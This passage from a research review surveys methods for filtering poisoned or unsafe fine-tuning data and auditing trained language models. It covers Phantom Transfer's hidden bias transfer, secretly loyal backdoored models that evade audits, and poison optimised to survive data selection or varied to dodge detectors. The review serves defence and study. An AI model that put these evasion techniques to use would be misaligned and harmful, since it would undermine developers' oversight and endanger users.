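A likely reason is that removing a large share of the data also removes examples that keep the model safe. Even when it removed only 20% of the data, the gradient filter discarded about 40% of the examples from two safety collections in Tulu 3, including plain refusals of harmful requests. A refusal and a harmful answer can share the same prompt, so they are easy to confuse. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, hides fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary ones and tests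 whether a method can find them without discarding safe examples that resemble them.

Long answers are also harder to filter by gradient, because most of the words in a harmful answer are harmless and their gradients obscure those of the harmful words. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, address this by combining attribution with a content classifier. The classifier picks fewer than 200 suspicious examples from a training set of over 40,000, people check them, and the method then searches for other examples with gradients similar to those of the confirmed ones. In one test, the researchers hid 97 unsafe exchanges among 41,573 ordinary ones. Across their jailbreaking tests, the method improved on the best existing detectors by at most 7.5% on a score that combines precision and recall, a modest gain for the extra work.

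Attribution can also use activations, as Xiao and Aranguri (2026) did in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* to trace a fault that nobody had planted in OLMo 2, an openly documented model. The last stage of its training used 378,341 pairs of answers written by twenty models and graded by GPT-4o, with one answer in each pair marked as better. The finished model refused harmful requests, but it complied 7.6% of the time when a request ended with a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit.

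Xiao and Aranguri collected 150 prompts that triggered the fault and measured how the model's activations differed between harmful and harmless replies. They then ranked the training pairs by how closely the activation difference between the answers marked better and worse matched this one. Many of the top pairs were mislabelled, with the harmful answer marked as better than the refusal. They retrained the model after each change to the data, so the results show how the examples affected the model.

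| Change to the training data | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None | 7.6% |
| Remove 30,000 random pairs | 6.7% |
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 2.9% |
| Swap the labels on the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 1.7% |
| Remove all pairs linked to four over-represented source models | 1.2% |

Swapping the labels lowered the model's score on a maths test from 72.5% to 68.2%, whereas removing pairs did not noticeably reduce it. The ranking cost about $30 in computing time, compared with $320 for a gradient method and $500 for an LLM judge. The $30 excludes the cost of training the faulty model, which the ranking requires. When the team removed only 3,000 pairs, the judge worked better than the ranking, leaving 3.5% of answers harmful compared with 5.1%.

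Some damage may be traceable to the training data only after it has happened. Fine-tuning a model on code with security flaws can make it give harmful advice about unrelated subjects. Reddy and colleagues tested whether gradients link the flawed code to that advice, using 6,000 flawed examples and 6,000 similar secure ones. In a Mistral model that already gave such advice, a random flawed example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time. In the same model before fine-tuning, this happened 43.1% of the time, slightly worse than chance. For a Qwen model, the figures were 60.4% after fine-tuning and 55.2% before. A developer who ran this filter before training would probably have missed the problem.

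### Which models wrote the data

Xiao and Aranguri's most effective change was dropping particular source models, which suggests that curators should know which models wrote their synthetic data. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, tested how the number and size of source models affect safety. They started from Dolly, a dataset with human-written answers, and had language models answer the same questions. One version used a single Llama model, and another mixed answers from four models of similar size. Small models had roughly 5 to 15 billion parameters, medium ones 50 to 150 billion, and large ones over 400 billion.

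They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on each version and sent them harmful requests wrapped in jailbreak prompts. The table shows the share of answers that an LLM judge rated as seriously harmful.

| Who wrote the fine-tuning answers | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 38.0% | 14.1% |
| People | 54.5% | 48.4% |
| One small model | 66.3% | 64.1% |
| Four small models | 59.4% | 39.6% |
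| One medium model | not tested | 21.9% |
| Four medium models | not tested | 28.8% |
| One large model | not tested | 30.1% |
| Four large models | not tested | 50.8% |

Every kind of fine-tuning made the models easier to jailbreak. Mixing sources reduced the harm when the models that generated the data were small and increased it when they were medium or large. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest, but didn't test, that large models each refuse in their own consistent way and that mixing them gives conflicting signals. The single source was always a Llama model, from the same family as the fine-tuned models, so the mixed sets differed from the single-source sets in model family as well as in number of sources. Schaffelder and Gatt acknowledge that they can't fully separate these effects. No one checked the judge's ratings by hand.

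When harmful requests came without a jailbreak, the 8B model gave seriously harmful answers 47.2% of the time after training on human-written answers, and at most 3.9% of the time after training on synthetic ones. Its answers after training on human data averaged about 2.8 out of 5 for quality, compared with 4.9 after synthetic data, so many of them would have been less useful to someone with bad intentions.

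All of this fine-tuning data was harmless, so the study measures a side effect of mixing data from different models and doesn't show what poisoned data from several models would do to a model trained on it. It does show that a curator can't assume data from several well-behaved models is safer than data from one.

### Comparing candidates with verified examples

Sometimes a curator already has a few examples that somebody has checked by hand. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, used just 22 of them, 20 clean and two poisoned, to search a set of 50,000 images with 500 poisoned ones. SAGE turns each image into an embedding and gives every unchecked image a score between 0 and 1:

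score = Σ exp(τsⱼ)gⱼ / Σ exp(τsⱼ)

The sums run over the verified images. The similarity between the candidate and verified image j is sⱼ, while gⱼ is 1 if that image is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The constant τ controls how much the closest matches dominate. A candidate equally similar to all 22 verified images would score 2/22, or 0.09. SAGE removes images that score 0.5 or more, so to be removed, a candidate has to be much closer to the two poisoned images than to the clean ones.

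In attacks that needed no trigger, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average. It also removed about 270 to 510 clean images, a false positive rate of 0.5% to 1%. It did worse on a larger image collection, where it found only half of the poisoned images, and against four backdoor attacks, which still worked 13% to 46% of the time.

Han and colleagues tested SAGE only on images, and they write that other kinds of data would need a separate evaluation. Text would be harder for two reasons. First, the 20 clean images covered all ten categories in the collection, and text has no such ready-made set of categories. When the researchers picked clean images without regard to category, SAGE removed about 1,500 to 2,200 clean images instead of around 200. Second, SAGE relies on poisoned items resembling each other. Han and colleagues note that an attacker could make the poison more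 varied, though this would weaken it somewhat. Using several models to write the poison might be an easy way to do this.

Finding the first poisoned examples can also be a lot of work. If 1% of a fine-tuning set is poisoned, a reader has to go through about 200 examples to find two. With 250 poisoned documents among 10 million, the reader would have to go through about 80,000. These figures assume that the reader recognises poison on sight, but readers often can't when it looks harmless.

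The closest equivalent for text is LARF, from *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (Li, Li et al., 2025). LARF finds the layer that matters most for refusals by scaling each layer's parameters slightly up or down and counting how many harmless but suspicious-sounding questions the model then refuses. It also uses a small set of harmful prompts, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. At the chosen layer, it scores each training example by its similarity to the harmful answers minus its similarity to the refusals.

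Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on the 1,000 Alpaca examples that LARF ranked as riskiest raised its rate of harmful answers on HarmBench from 3.5% to 39%. The rate was 18.5% with random examples and zero with those ranked safest. Using LARF to clean coding, medical and maths datasets had a smaller benefit, lowering the rate of harmful answers from two Llama models by 0 to 6 percentage points compared with random filtering. In the DataShield experiments on Alpaca and Dolly, the models' rate of harmful answers on DirectHarm4 was 1 to 8 percentage points higher with LARF than with DataShield.

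### When each method is practical

| Method | Access needed | Examples needed | Time to score the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataShield | Activations of the model that the developer will fine-tune | 100 harmful prompts, each with a harmful answer and a refusal | 10,000 examples in 30 minutes on one processor |
| LARF | Activations, and the ability to alter individual layers | A small set of harmful prompts with both kinds of answer, plus questions that models wrongly refuse | 10,000 examples in 10 minutes on one processor |
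| Gradient attribution (Reddy and colleagues) | Gradients of a small open-weight model | 43,469 unsafe answers | 939,343 examples in an hour on eight processors |
| Activation attribution (Xiao and Aranguri) | Activations of the model before training, and a trained copy with the fault | 150 prompts that set off the fault | 378,341 pairs in 12 hours on one processor |
| SAGE | None to the final model, but a separate model for embeddings | 22 verified examples, including two poisoned ones | 50,000 images in 4 minutes on one processor |

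The times are only roughly comparable because the researchers used different processors and models. At its measured speed, DataShield would need about 47 hours on one processor to score Tulu 3. The gradient method took about eight processor-hours, but with a model less than a tenth of the size.

A company that fine-tunes its own model on customers' files is in the best position to use DataShield or LARF. It has access to the model's activations, the files are often small, and the check adds less than an hour for 10,000 examples. But customers may object to losing a fifth of their data, especially if the fine-tuned model gets worse at the task they wanted.

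Developers who fine-tune a model through a company's service usually can't see its activations. Zhang and colleagues leave filtering for such closed models to future work. Developers could instead score the data with a small open-weight model, since scores from a small Qwen model helped filter data for Llama and Olmo. But Reddy and colleagues found in tests with flawed code that gradients from one model don't always carry over to another, so developers should also compare the fine-tuned model's refusals with the original's.

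Attribution suits a developer who has a very large dataset, or who has found a fault in a finished model and wants to repair the data before retraining. A method like SAGE makes most sense after an investigation has confirmed some poisoned examples, but someone would first have to show that it works on text.

DataShield, LARF and the gradient filter only rank examples, so the curator has to choose how many to remove. A 20% cut removes 2,000 examples from a set of 10,000 whether or not the set is poisoned. The cut may make the set safer to train on, but it does little to help someone judge whether the set is clean.

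## Poison that passes the filters, and audits of the trained model

Draganov and colleagues tested poison that doesn't teach a model to comply with harmful requests, so a filter such as DataShield might miss it. They found that a teacher model's liking for a subject can pass to other models through training answers that never mention the subject.

### Phantom Transfer

The experiment imitates a developer who fine-tunes an assistant to give short answers. Its 52,000 examples use everyday requests from the Alpaca dataset. The teacher model that wrote the answers was either Google's open-weight Gemma 3 12B or OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and it was biased towards Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin or the United Kingdom. The team discarded every answer that recognisably referred to the subject of the bias. Most of the remaining answers looked like ordinary short replies, such as unit conversions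 and one-line definitions.

The researchers trained four student models on each set: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma 3 12B and OLMo 2 13B. To measure the attack success rate, they asked each student 50 questions about its favourite religion, president, leader or country, and counted how often it named the planted one. Students trained on clean answers named it less than 1% of the time. The average was 51% for students trained on Gemma's poisoned answers and 37% for those trained on GPT-4.1's. Draganov and colleagues report an average of 51% for all 32 poisoned students, but their detailed results average 44%.

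They then tried 11 defences on the data. Six of them ran on Gemma's answers for all four students:

- removing a random 10% of the examples, as a control
- removing examples with unusually frequent words, compared either with ordinary Alpaca answers or with a clean version of the same set
- removing examples flagged by an LLM judge, which either looked for suspicious themes itself or knew the planted subject and how the attack worked
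- having another model paraphrase every answer

The table shows the attack success rate for each subject, averaged over the four students.

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 82% | 25% | 34% | 51% |
| Random removal | 63% | 82% | 36% | 42% | 56% |
| Word frequency, ordinary comparison | 66% | 80% | 23% | 37% | 52% |
| Word frequency, clean comparison | 61% | 81% | 36% | 34% | 53% |
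| Uninformed judge | 72% | 73% | 33% | 36% | 53% |
| Informed judge | 55% | 72% | 26% | 38% | 48% |
| Paraphrasing | 41% | 50% | 16% | 37% | 36% |

The average rose by five points after examples were removed at random, which should make almost no difference. The results for individual students varied even more. OLMo 2 named Stalin 2% of the time with no defence and 35% after random removal. Differences of a few points between the filters therefore mean little. Only paraphrasing clearly weakened the attack, and it did nothing against the bias towards the UK.

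The success rates are also weaker evidence about the filters than they seem, because every example in these sets was poisoned. This attack depends on the share of examples that are poisoned, and no filter can lower that share when all of them are, so even a good filter might have seemed to fail here.

Recall is better evidence, and it was very low. The word-frequency filters caught 4% to 5% of the poisoned examples, the uninformed judge about 1% or less, and the informed judge between 1.4% and 5.8%. The ordinary word-frequency filter also flagged 3.6% of clean answers, and the uninformed judge flagged 7.8%. In a mixed set, that filter would therefore have removed clean and poisoned examples at similar rates, and the judge would have removed a larger share of the clean ones.

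The same kinds of defence worked on cruder attacks. Both the word-frequency filter and the judge caught every example of a standard backdoor with an odd trigger word. When GPT-5 was told how an attack hid a code in innocent-looking answers, it removed all 1,035 coded examples and kept all 1,035 harmless ones.

Low recall against Phantom Transfer was almost guaranteed because the judge, GPT-5.1-mini, was the same model the team had already used to remove suspicious examples while preparing the poison. Real attackers could also filter their poison with the judge's model, but the test doesn't show how well a different judge would have done.

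The other five defences were tested only on GPT-4.1 Mini. Four of them looked for outliers or clusters among the examples' embeddings, and the model still named the planted subject 30% to 82% of the time. The fifth was a classifier trained on the actual poison for all four subjects, which no real defender would have. It distinguished clean text and the four kinds of poison with about 40% accuracy, against 20% for guessing. It reduced the bias towards Stalin from 65% to 0%, Catholicism from 66% to 34%, Reagan from 76% to 56%, and the UK from 46% to 36%. Filtering with the classifier also left much smaller training sets, of 4,266 to 11,965 examples, which may account for some of the reduction.

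### How far the result extends

Draganov and colleagues acknowledge that mixing in clean data can weaken the attack, though a developer needs enough trusted data to do this. The attack's strength also depends on the type of request in the poisoned data. After training on 5,000 poisoned examples, Gemma 3 named Catholicism more than half the time if the examples answered open-ended requests, but less than 20% of the time if they answered moderately open ones. A request for a story gives the teacher more room to express a bias than a question about arithmetic does.

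The attack was also unreliable across subjects. In a further test, GPT-4.1 Mini wrote 10,000 examples favouring each of 30 famous people, and three sizes of Gemma 3 were trained on them. The planted name appeared at least 20 percentage points more often for four people in the smallest model, six in the middle one and eight in the largest. That rate did not change in any model for Pablo Picasso, George Orwell or Angela Merkel. This measure could miss a weaker bias, because a model might become more favourable to Picasso without calling him its favourite person.

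Results for one student model don't predict results for another. After training on 20,000 of Gemma's answers, Qwen3 14B named Reagan 96% of the time and Catholicism 12% of the time. Gemma 4 12B named Reagan 6% of the time and Catholicism 38%.

Nearly all of these tests planted a preference, which is much milder than a willingness to help with crimes. The team also planted some false self-descriptions in Llama 3.1 8B. After poisoned training, the model claimed to be conscious in 56% of answers and to be smarter than other models or people in 100%. After clean training, the rates were 16% and 10%. None of these experiments tested whether a willingness to answer harmful requests would spread in the same way.

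In one small test, the team trained GPT-4.1 Mini on a mixture of equal numbers of answers from Gemma 3 and GPT-4.1.

| Subject | Gemma 3's answers only | GPT-4.1's answers only | Half from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 20% | 44% |
| Reagan | 76% | 42% | 22% |
| UK | 46% | 62% | 44% |

The bias persisted when the two teachers' data was mixed, but the mixture was never more effective than the better teacher's data alone. For Reagan and the UK, it was less effective than either teacher's data alone. This is some evidence that using several models does not make this kind of poison stronger. The mixed sets contained only requests that both teachers had answered, so their size and content may explain part of the difference.

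### Looking at the whole set

Each example in Phantom Transfer reveals almost nothing, but the bias may become visible when a curator averages thousands of them. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, tried this. They had clean models answer the same requests, then calculated a signature for the suspect set:

signature = average of [e(answer) − e(clean answers to the same request)]

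Here e is the embedding of a text, averaged where there are several clean answers. The signature was compared with the embeddings of 780 topics, and the 20 closest were listed. When the clean answers came from an unbiased copy of the teacher, the list contained a word related to the planted subject for 97% of the sets, and a word related to any given wrong subject 7% of the time. When the teacher was unknown and the clean answers came from other models, these rates were 57% and 11%.

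On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is guessing, the method scored 0.83 when the teacher was known and 0.46 when it wasn't. This improves on the filters in Phantom Transfer, though a curator would seldom know the teacher. The method often finds a general category such as religion, and tends to confuse Reagan with Stalin. It also can't distinguish a set that favours a subject from one that attacks it.

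Jürß and Liò tested only fully poisoned datasets, each with a single bias. Because the signature is an average, a bias in a tenth of the answers would contribute only a tenth as much to it. They also found that different teachers express the same bias in different vocabulary, so poison from several models might give a less distinct signature, but they didn't test such a mixture.

Even a successful result would show the curator only that something is wrong with the set, not which examples to delete. The practical response would therefore be to reject the whole set or ask where it came from.

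### Contributed and selected data

Poison meant to extract other contributors' instructions can also get past filters. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, researchers hid 100 such examples among 5,040 ordinary ones, and five of the nine anomaly-detector settings found none of them. The best setting found 39%, but 63% of the examples it flagged were harmless. An LLM judge found 4%, and more than 98% of the examples it flagged were harmless.

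Removing 39% of the poison would probably not have stopped the attack. It would have left about 60 poisoned examples, and in several of the tests 50 worked about as well as 100 or 200.

Many developers also select data for quality, keeping the examples that a scoring model rates highest. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*, mixed 100 poisoned examples with 1,900 clean ones and discarded the lowest-rated part of the set. Discarding 10% of the data removed 70% of the poison when it was openly harmful, and discarding 30% removed 94%. But when the poison had been optimised to score well, more than 90% of it survived even after they discarded 90% of the data.

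Selection then raised the share of poisoned examples from 5% of the set to roughly 46% (about 91 of 200). An LLM judge rated the harmfulness of each fine-tuned model's answers to harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Clean data, after selection | With optimised poison, no selection | With optimised poison, after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.13 | 1.65 | 2.55 | 3.30 |
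| Llama 3 8B | 1.28 | 1.73 | 3.94 | 4.01 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 1.69 | 1.69 | 3.42 | 3.43 |

The main experiments select examples by quality scores, which aren't meant to detect harm. Li and colleagues report that moderation tools rated the optimised examples as less openly harmful, so a content classifier would be weaker against them too. The main experiments don't include a filter that scores each example by its effect on the model. Such a filter might do better, since the optimised examples still changed the models much as openly harmful ones would.

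### Questioning the finished model

Because poison can get through every check on the data, a developer should also audit the trained model before releasing it. Standard benchmarks are a poor substitute for an audit, since they missed the poisoned medical models. They might have given some warning of Phantom Transfer, though Draganov and colleagues give this little attention. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test of general knowledge, GPT-4.1 Mini scored 56% after training on Gemma's clean answers and between 23% and 36% after training on its poisoned ones. But the gap was much smaller when GPT-4.1 had written the answers, and a developer would need a comparable clean model to see it.

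An audit looks for unwanted behaviour directly. Draganov and colleagues tried three kinds.

- In automated questioning, one language model holds a long conversation with the suspect model and tries to expose a problem, and another scores the transcript. They used Petri, an open-source tool for this.
- In a completion audit, the auditor writes the opening words of the model's own answer, for example a statement about where its loyalty lies, and lets the model finish. They could do this only with the open-weight models.
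- In direct questioning, the auditor simply asks about the model's favourite things, its loyalties or what it should avoid mentioning.

For the last two, GPT-5 read the answers and judged whether anything was wrong. The audits covered models with a constant bias towards Reagan and backdoored models that favoured Catholicism only when a prompt hinted at Reagan. The table shows how often GPT-5 judged that something was wrong.

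| Audit | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 Mini | Gemma 3 | OLMo 2 | Unpoisoned Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions, constant bias | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| Direct questions, backdoor | 20% | 10% | 80% | 0% | 10% |
| Completion, constant bias | – | – | 60% | 100% | 40% |
| Completion, backdoor | – | – | 50% | 10% | 40% |

Direct questions showed that every model with a constant bias was odd, but seldom showed what was wrong with it. Depending on the model, GPT-5 recognised that someone had steered the model's opinions in 0% to 60% of cases, and mentioned Reagan, whom the models favoured, in 0% to 40%. The models may have seemed odd partly because they were trained on very short answers, which also made them unlike an ordinary Gemma 3.

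GPT-5 also falsely flagged the unpoisoned model in 30% of direct-question tests on one occasion and 10% on another. All the figures are multiples of 10%, so each probably comes from about ten verdicts, and a difference of 10 or 20 points could easily be due to chance.

Petri hardly separated poisoned models from clean ones. With the default instructions, the models with a constant bias scored between 6.2 and 7.8 on its 0 to 10 scale for behaviour that needs attention, and the clean model scored 6.4. Instructions to look for favouritism didn't help much, as the biased models then scored between 4.0 and 6.4 and the clean model scored 4.5.

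### Why backdoors are harder to find

An auditor usually doesn't know a backdoor's trigger. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) describes the same problem in ordinary testing, where a compromised model can seem fully functional because the test set doesn't contain the trigger. In the Phantom Transfer audits of backdoored models, GPT-5 never mentioned Reagan or Catholicism. When Petri was instructed to look for backdoor-like behaviour, its scores for that behaviour ranged from 2.3 to 5.2, and the clean model scored 4.8.

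Some tools try to reconstruct a trigger by searching for words that change the model's behaviour. This can't work if the trigger isn't a set of words. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) considers models poisoned to misbehave on one kind of task, with no phrase that switches the behaviour on or off. The auditor knows neither the task nor the content the attacker planted.

A backdoor can respond to more prompts than the attacker intended, which gives an auditor a chance to find it. Phantom Transfer's backdoored models also named Catholicism more often when a prompt mentioned the United States, so an auditor could notice something without guessing Reagan's name. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) measured how often a simple backdoor went off without its trigger. This happened on up to 21% of other prompts early in training, but only 1% after 16,000 examples.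 At 1%, an auditor who asked 30 ordinary questions would have a 26% chance of seeing it, and one who asked 300 would have a 95% chance. Anyone would recognise the planted response, a blatant declaration of love for a politician, but a subtle one could appear in the transcripts without anybody noticing.

Their main experiment used a more flexible kind of poison. They trained Qwen 2.5 models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only with users who already held extreme views. The models did this in about 70% of suitable test conversations, refused when the acts would benefit someone else, and treated other users normally. They also trained three more 7-billion-parameter models on data that was 3% to 12.5% poisoned.

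Lamerton and Roger then audited the models with different amounts of information. Their fixed methods included direct questions and prompts for the model to complete, and they collected 30 answers from each model for each method. They checked by hand every answer that the LLM judge flagged.

| What the auditor knew | Highest detection rate, direct questions | Highest detection rate, completing the model's answer |
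|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden aims | 0% | 0% |
| Models can be secretly loyal to someone | 0% | 0% |
| Which users set off the behaviour | 0% | 0% |
| Which politician the model favoured | 17% | 3% |

Across all seven models and five methods, none of the 3,150 answers in the first three rows revealed the loyalty. Petri did no better with the same information. Surprisingly, knowing which users set off the behaviour didn't help, perhaps because fixed questions don't resemble a real conversation with such a user closely enough. Even when the auditors knew the politician, direct questions worked in at most 3% of attempts on the three models trained on diluted poison.

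Given full information about the politician and the users, Petri elicited the behaviour from the three main models in 40% to 50% of conversations. But the smallest untrained model also gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of conversations. Auditors therefore need a clean model for comparison, and they should repeat the test with other politicians' names. When Lamerton and Roger tested other names on the 7-billion-parameter model, three of Petri's four scores were higher for the right politician than for the alternatives.

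An auditor could in principle try every combination of politician and kind of user. With 100 politicians, 50 kinds of user and 20 conversations for each pair, that would take 100,000 conversations per model. Lamerton and Roger consider such a search too expensive unless the auditor can narrow the list, for example by starting with the people most likely to have arranged an attack.

Checking the training data worked better for this poison. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated 100 random conversations from each of the diluted sets from 1 to 5 for how worrying they were. Of the conversations it rated 5, five out of seven were poisoned in the set with 12.5% poison, three out of five at 6.25%, and one out of three at 3.125%. These numbers are tiny, but a single conversation that encourages political violence is enough to make a developer investigate. Unlike the poison in Phantom Transfer, this poison was openly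 harmful, so a judge could recognise it by reading it.

The hardest case is therefore a backdoor planted through innocent-looking data, where reading the examples and questioning the model can both fail. A developer with access to the model's activations can try examining those instead. Lamerton and Roger cite earlier work in which simple classifiers detected backdoors from activations, though nobody had shown that this works on models trained to hide their backdoors. Draganov and colleagues suggest comparing activations before and after fine-tuning. This requires both versions of the model, and someone who downloads a finished model may not have the earlier one.
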